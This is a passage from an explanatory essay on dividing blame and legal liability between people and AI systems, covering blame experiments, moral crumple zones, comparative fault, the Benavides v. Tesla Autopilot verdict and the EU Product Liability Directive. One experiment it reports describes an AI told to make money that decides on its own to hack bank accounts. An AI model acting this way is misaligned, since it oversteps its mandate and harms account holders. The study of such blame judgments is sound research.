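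A just culture can also hold people to account for what they do next. Mui and colleagues want their reviews to be "blame-free but not accountability-free", so every corrective action has a named owner and a deadline. If the department head promises to shorten the reading lists by March and doesn't, the hospital knows whom to ask. This makes repeats less likely, but it gives little satisfaction to someone already harmed. That person's claim belongs in separate proceedings, which Annex 13 allows.

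The argument for protection is much weaker for companies than for front-line staff. An employee may hide a mistake for fear of losing their job, and protecting them can bring out information that nobody else has. A vendor that already knows its software misses faint tumours should have to disclose this even without a promise of leniency. Companies also have more influence over an investigation's findings, especially if they conduct it themselves. In March 2026, ICAO approved guidance for countries whose investigators have a conflict of interest. It suggests delegating the work to another country or inviting outside observers. AI companies often investigate their own systems, and a hospital could reasonably ask its vendor for similar safeguards before accepting that a missed cancer was nobody's fault.

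## Assigning blame and legal fault

Shorter reading lists and better software do little for the patient whose cancer the hospital has already missed. Compensation, or a ruling that someone did wrong, has to come from proceedings separate from the accident investigation. The patient's lawyer would have to prove that the wrong mark or the hurried reading helped cause the miss, though proving this would not be enough to win the case.

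### What blame needs besides a cause

Blame also requires that somebody failed to meet a standard of conduct. Malpractice law compares a radiologist with a reasonably competent colleague, which supplies the baseline that the earlier calculations had to leave open. For the AI, the question is usually whether the vendor sold a defective product. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) sets out the two tests that Florida's courts use. Under the *consumer-expectations test*, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the *risk-utility test*, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without that design.

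A single wrong mark is not enough to fail either test. Suppose the software misses 5% of visible tumours, no rival product does better, and the vendor told the hospital so. The wrong mark can then be a but-for cause of the missed cancer even though nobody was at fault for the mark.

People also expect whoever they blame to have had some control over the harm and to have been able to foresee it. A radiologist with 36 seconds per scan had little control over the pace, while the manager who set the list of scans had more control and could have predicted the result. Courts deal with part of this through *proximate cause*, a rule that usually limits liability to the kinds of harm that made the conduct risky.

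Somebody must also be able to answer for the fault, by paying or accepting punishment, and an AI system can do neither. If the vendor, the hospital and the radiologist all met their standards, nobody is left to answer for the AI's mistake. Philosophers call this a *responsibility gap*.

### How people divide blame

Juries decide many of these questions in the United States, so it matters how ordinary people blame humans and machines. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues gave participants descriptions of fatal crashes in which a person and a machine shared control of a car. When only one had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether person or machine. When both had made mistakes, participants blamed the person more. The researchers worried that juries would be too lenient about faulty automation,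 and suggested that regulators set the safety standards instead.

In *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg studied a milder failure, being late for work. They showed 50 people 16 simulated commutes in which a person and an AI shared the driving and arrived late. Partway through each trip, the person decided which of them would drive the rest of the way. Participants held the person more responsible than the AI, especially when the person had made a poor decision given what they knew at the time. Participants' ratings of the AI's responsibility mostly tracked how long it had driven.

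But-for reasoning had less influence than a lawyer might expect. On a scale of 0 to 100, participants rated the person only about 6.5 points higher when the opposite decision would have got the person to work on time, and that difference could have been due to chance. For 21 of the 50 participants, the best predictor of their rating was how long the person had driven.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied who made the harmful choice. In their basic story, a user tells an AI system to make money, and it decides to do so by hacking bank accounts. In another version, the user tells it to hack the accounts. They then swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and a person did the hacking. Different groups of participants rated each version, and the average blame, out of 100, was:

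| Role | When a person had this role | When an AI had this role |
|---|---|---|
| Told the other to make money | 50 | 26 |
| Received that instruction and chose to hack | 94 | 74 |
| Told the other to hack | 87 | 57 |
| Hacked on instructions | 87 | 47 |

An AI that chose to hack got more blame than the user who had only asked for money. But in every role, a person got 20 to 40 points more blame than an AI did. Participants therefore seem to have considered both who chose the crime and whether that party was human.

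This helps reconcile some of the findings. The user who asked for money had done nothing obviously wrong, so it isn't surprising that the AI got more blame, whereas Awad and colleagues found a bias against humans when both parties had made mistakes. Some findings still conflict, because among the earlier studies that Carro and Lagnado list, two on self-driving cars found that people blamed humans less than the systems, and one in healthcare found that people judged both fairly similarly.

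In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked 652 American adults to act as mock jurors and judge a radiologist whose patient was suing over a missed brain bleed or lung cancer. In the brain-bleed case, about 73% sided with the patient if an AI system had detected the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed with it, compared with 50% if the AI had also missed the bleed and 56% if the radiologist had not used AI.

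Some of that difference is reasonable, because an AI warning gives the radiologist a reason to look again. The strength of that reason depends on how often the AI raises false alarms, and participants were more lenient when they learned that rate. The radiologist in the invented case agreed with the AI, so a jury might be fairly sympathetic. The same pattern gives radiologists a reason to agree with AI warnings they believe are wrong, since a record of overruling a correct warning would look bad in court.

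How a lawyer describes the AI may also affect blame. Carro and Lagnado told one group that the system consisted of a language model, which planned the hacking, and a separate tool, which carried it out. The user who had asked for money did the same thing as before, but average blame for the user fell from 50 to 28. Adding a developer who had skipped safety tests also made participants see the user as less of a cause, but hardly changed their ratings of the AI. A radiologist's lawyer could use this by describing the scanning software as a chain of components from several companies.

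Individuals also disagreed widely. In the first of these experiments, ratings of how much the user had caused the loss had a standard deviation of 33 points. If groups of eight such people averaged their ratings, two groups would typically differ by about 13 points. Real jurors deliberate, which may reduce the differences or let one forceful person decide the result.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people who work with automation can shield the technology from blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. When a complex system fails, the nearest human takes the blame despite having had limited control, and the reputation of the system and its makers survives. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck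 open, but the control panel light showed only that it had received the signal to close. Much of the blame still went to the operators.

The experiments support part of this idea. People tend to blame a human more than a machine for the same conduct, and Awad and colleagues' result for cases where both err is what Elish would predict. But the person nearest to the machine doesn't always get most of the blame. In the hacking story, the user was the only person directly involved, yet participants blamed the AI more. When the story included a careless developer, participants shifted some of the responsibility away from the user, so a crumple zone probably works best when nobody mentions the company.

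The Tempe crash is a stronger example. Arizona prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime, but they charged the operator with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. She had been watching a television show, so the case doesn't show that an innocent person took the blame. The crumple zone idea is more useful for explaining who gets blamed than for judging whether that person deserves it. Here the blame fell on the operator, even though federal investigators had found serious failures in Uber's management.

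### How courts reach a percentage

In a civil claim, a court normally decides whether a party is liable at all before it divides responsibility by percentage. The claimant must prove both causation and either fault or a defect on the *balance of probabilities*, meaning that each is more likely than not.

This rule can produce odd results across many cases. Among 100 patients with scans like the one in the invented case, a hurried radiologist who sees wrong marks misses 60 cancers. Suppose the software is defective and the invented figures are the only evidence of causation. Each of the 60 patients can show a probability of at least 0.67 that the wrong mark was necessary for the miss, so the vendor is liable to all of them, although correct marks might have prevented only 40 of the misses. The patients can show only a probability of at least 0.50 that the hurried reading was necessary, which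 is just short of the standard, so all 60 claims against the radiologist would fail, although careful reading would have prevented at least 30 of the misses. Real courts also hear evidence about the individual patient, which could change the result in either direction.

In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's delay had reduced a cancer patient's chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected the claim because the patient would probably not have survived that long even without the delay. Some American states instead award damages in proportion to the lost chance.

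If several parties pass the test, many American courts ask the jury to divide the fault among them by percentage. Under *comparative fault*, the claimant's own percentage reduces the award. Suppose a jury values a patient's harm at $1 million and assigns 50% of the fault to the vendor, 30% to the hospital and 20% to the patient, who ignored a letter about a follow-up scan. The patient can recover at most $800,000.

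Who pays the $800,000 depends on another rule. Under *several liability*, the vendor owes $500,000 and the hospital $300,000. If the vendor is bankrupt, the patient loses the vendor's part. Under *joint and several liability*, the patient can collect the full amount from either one, and whoever pays must try to recover the other's part. If the vendor is bankrupt, the hospital bears that loss instead of the patient.

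Many states also deny compensation to a claimant who bears at least half of the fault or, in some states, more than half. A difference of a few percentage points can therefore determine whether the claimant gets a large payment or nothing.

### Benavides v. Tesla

The best-known verdict dividing fault between a person and an automated system came from a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on April 25, 2019. George McGee was driving home in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, steered the car and capped its speed at 45 miles per hour on that road. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 miles per hour. This overrode the cap, but Autopilot kept steering.

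McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at the end of the road and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered serious injuries.

There was strong evidence against McGee. He told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking, and admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, about 11 seconds' travel at his speed. Both sides agreed that if he had done his job as the driver, he could have avoided the crash or made it less severe. In three months of owning the car, he had received 23 "strikeouts" from Autopilot for inattention. He had often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and resuming Autopilot.

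There was also evidence against Tesla. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it gave no warning of them and didn't brake. According to the manual, Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was only for highways and limited-access roads, but Tesla let drivers switch it on elsewhere. Tesla had recorded McGee's misuse without significantly restricting his access. It was disputed whether pressing the accelerator had also disabled the emergency brakes.

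Tesla argued before the trial that McGee alone was to blame. Judge Beth Bloom held that his careless driving did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly because he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*). She let claims of defective design and failure to warn go to a jury and dismissed claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation.

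### The missing crash data

The best evidence of what the car had detected was a "collision snapshot", and for years the victims' lawyers couldn't get it. Thadani and Siddiqui trace what happened to it in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*. The car uploaded the snapshot to Tesla's servers immediately after the crash and marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally did. According to a Tesla engineer's testimony, someone at the company probably deleted the copy in the central database later. When a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, a technician told him the data was corrupted.

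In October 2024, a hacker working for the victims' lawyers found the snapshot data in a copy of the Autopilot computer's contents, along with confirmation that Tesla had received it. Tesla later said it had the data on its own servers all along but had been unable to find it. Bloom found insufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but she ordered it to repay what the victims had spent recovering it.

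The recovered data did not settle who was to blame. It showed that the car detected a vehicle at about 170 feet and a pedestrian at about 116 feet. Tesla's lawyer said this proved that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching, while the victims' lawyer said it proved that the car had failed to warn him. Both readings are partly right. At 62 miles per hour, the car would cover 170 feet in less than two seconds, so a warning might well have come too late for a man reaching for his phone, but immediate automatic braking could have slowed the car considerably. An attentive driver had much longer to react, because the junction was visible from much farther away than 170 feet.

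### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled with the victims. Tesla's compensatory damages were $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury had valued their losses at about $59 million and $70 million, and Tesla owed only its 33% share because Florida has largely abolished joint and several liability. The jury added $200 million in *punitive damages*, which are meant to punish and deter, bringing the total to about $243 million.

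The verdict only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone. The driver, as the nearest human, was assigned two thirds of the fault, but Tesla was still ordered to pay $242 million. The victims were also bystanders. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the drivers themselves, and that under most states' rules, a driver with two thirds of the fault would have recovered nothing.

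Tesla (2025) requested judgment in its favour or a new trial, arguing that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash and that McGee alone caused it. It also called the 33% "manifestly against the weight of the evidence". Bloom denied the request in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict.

Tesla appealed to the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. In July 2026, business groups filed briefs supporting Tesla, as did Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the states want the court to throw out the judgment, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

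The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punishing Tesla makes no sense when the jury found the driver mainly responsible. This argument is weak because a party with a small share of the fault can still have behaved outrageously. Whether Tesla behaved that way is a separate question, and Florida law sets a high standard for proving it.

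### What the 33% measures

The 33% measures neither the probability that Tesla caused the crash nor how much of the crash Tesla caused. To hold Tesla liable at all, the jury had to find a probability above 50% that a defect or an inadequate warning was a cause. An attentive driver would probably have prevented the deaths and injuries, and according to the victims, a better car would have too. If so, McGee's inattention and the car's design were both but-for causes, and causation alone gives no reason to assign McGee twice Tesla's share. A Shapley calculation would produce 33% only if a better design had about a two-thirds chance of preventing a crash that attentive driving would certainly have prevented, and nothing suggests that the jury reasoned this way.

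The figure is better understood as the jury's judgment of how seriously each party fell short, made after it had found that each was a cause. Looking for a phone at 62 miles per hour seems worse to most people than selling a car that allows it. A jury can reasonably make that comparison, but it is a moral one, and no crash data could confirm that 33% is right and 25% is wrong.

The jury's single percentage also doesn't show which arguments against Tesla the jurors accepted. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on such roads, used a camera to check that drivers were watching, made the car brake for obstacles outside its lane, and given better warnings. These changes would have had different chances of preventing the crash. The victims' experts conceded that McGee might have been distracted by his phone even without Autopilot, which weakens the argument for blocking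 Autopilot more than the argument that the car should have braked.

Some of it may reflect what Tesla did after the crash. According to Tesla, the judge ruled that its handling of the data was irrelevant to punitive damages, but let the victims' lawyers argue that it showed "consciousness of guilt" about the defects. An expert witness for the victims told the press she thought the jury had awarded the punitive damages because of a cover-up, though she can't know what the jurors were thinking. Losing data in the months after a crash can't have helped cause it, so it should not raise a party's share of fault for the crash unless it is evidence of an earlier fault.

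The 33% still affects how much Tesla must pay. It reduces the compensatory damages, and if the appeal court accepts Tesla's reading of Florida's limit, punitive damages will be capped at three times that reduced amount, or about $128 million.

No one can apply the 33% to other crashes either. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes an earlier trial over a fatal crash in which the driver had been drinking, and the jury found Tesla not to blame. In 2026 a Tesla left the road in Texas and killed Martha Avila inside her house. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator, whereas McGee had pressed his by no more than 20%. The automation is harder to blame when the driver takes more control, but Marquette University Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot”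 Crash* (2026) suggests that both cars may have ignored the end of the drivable road.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

A new EU law makes it easier for people to claim compensation for harm from defective products. Directive 2024/2853 replaces rules from 1985 and covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A claimant doesn't need to prove that the manufacturer was careless, but must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Several provisions make that easier:

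- *Disclosure.* If the claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to hand over relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must consider trade secrets.
- *Presumption of defect.* The court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent such harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
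- *Presumption of causation.* If the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
- *Excessive difficulty.* If technical or scientific complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided that the claimant shows that what it presumes is likely.

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions, but rebutting causation could be very hard when the harm is a missed cancer. Suppose the patient proves that the software was defective because it overlooked tumours it should have detected. A missed cancer is typical of that defect, so the vendor would have to prove that this radiologist would have missed this tumour anyway. On the invented figures, the chance of that is at most one-third. The vendor would therefore bear the uncertainty about a single case,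 which normally falls on the claimant.

The disclosure rule would also have helped the victims in the Tesla case, who spent years trying to get the collision snapshot. But it covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", and European courts may have to decide whether that includes data a company has on its servers but says it can't find. If a company loses that argument, the court presumes only that the product was defective. The claimant still has to prove causation or qualify for the separate presumption of it.

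Under the directive, a manufacturer also can't reduce what it owes the victim by showing that someone else's conduct helped cause the damage, although the victim's own fault can reduce the award. The software vendor would therefore owe the patient full compensation even if the radiologist had hurried, and could then try to recover part of it from the hospital under national law. If the Key Largo jury had applied this rule and valued the losses at the same amount, Tesla would have owed the victims about $129 million in compensation instead of $42.6 million. However, European courts usually award much smaller sums, and the directive doesn't provide for punitive damages.

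Each member state must put the directive into its own law by December 9, 2026, so the exact wording and procedure will differ between countries. If a country misses the deadline, a patient there generally can't rely on the directive directly against a private company. Courts there must still interpret existing national law to match the directive as far as possible, but this may not allow them to create a new presumption.

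Software that the hospital bought before that date stays under the old rules, unless a later change is substantial enough to make it a new product. National law still governs claims that the hospital or the radiologist was careless. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to help people prove fault in cases involving AI, but decided in 2025 to withdraw it.

### Whether attribution is reliable enough for blame

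A critic can fairly argue that methods that often pick the wrong step in a failed run should not be used to decide who was at fault. Even if an organisation can correct the total across many incidents, the correction does not help a vendor or employee whom the method has wrongly blamed.

Lawyers reply that courts have always had to decide under uncertainty. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, and nobody could tell whose shot had hit his eye. California's Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that the shot wasn't his, and since neither could, both were liable. Refusing to decide would have left the whole loss with the one person who had done nothing wrong. The same argument applies to the patient with the missed cancer, who would bear the loss if the court declined to attribute the error.

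This is a good reason to accept imperfect findings for compensation, but it doesn't show that the findings are accurate. Nobody can check a jury's percentages against a known answer, and the experiments suggest that irrelevant details can change them substantially. Courts have safeguards that an automated judge lacks, since the parties can see the evidence, question the experts and appeal. Those safeguards work better for facts, such as whether the car detected the Tahoe, than for the final division of fault into 67 and 33 percent.

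Strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, only partly avoids the problem. The claims against Tesla were strict-liability claims, and the jury still had to find a defect, decide whether it had caused the harm and compare Tesla's responsibility with McGee's. The EU's approach goes further by keeping that comparison out of the victim's claim. The vendor and the hospital may still argue about it afterwards, but unlike a patient, they can agree on a rule in advance and insure against the result.

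Tesla and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argue that companies will leave out useful safety features if juries punish them when reckless drivers misuse those features. This could happen, particularly if the awards are unpredictable, but liability can also encourage improvements. After the verdict, Tesla settled several other cases and stopped using the name Autopilot, which critics had long called misleading.

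The case for accepting uncertain findings is weakest when they lead to punishment. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt for much the same reason that Blackstone consistency gives each party its lowest plausible share of blame. A hospital deciding whether to discipline the radiologist should be similarly cautious and allow for outcome bias among the reviewers. A finding that the radiologist bears 40% of the error is not enough, because a formula can produce that figure for someone who was doing their best with an unmanageable list. Better evidence would be that the list was manageable that day, that the radiologist spent far less time than usual on the scan, and that colleagues who saw the same wrong mark caught the tumour. That evidence would justify the same response whether the AI's share was 10% or 90%.
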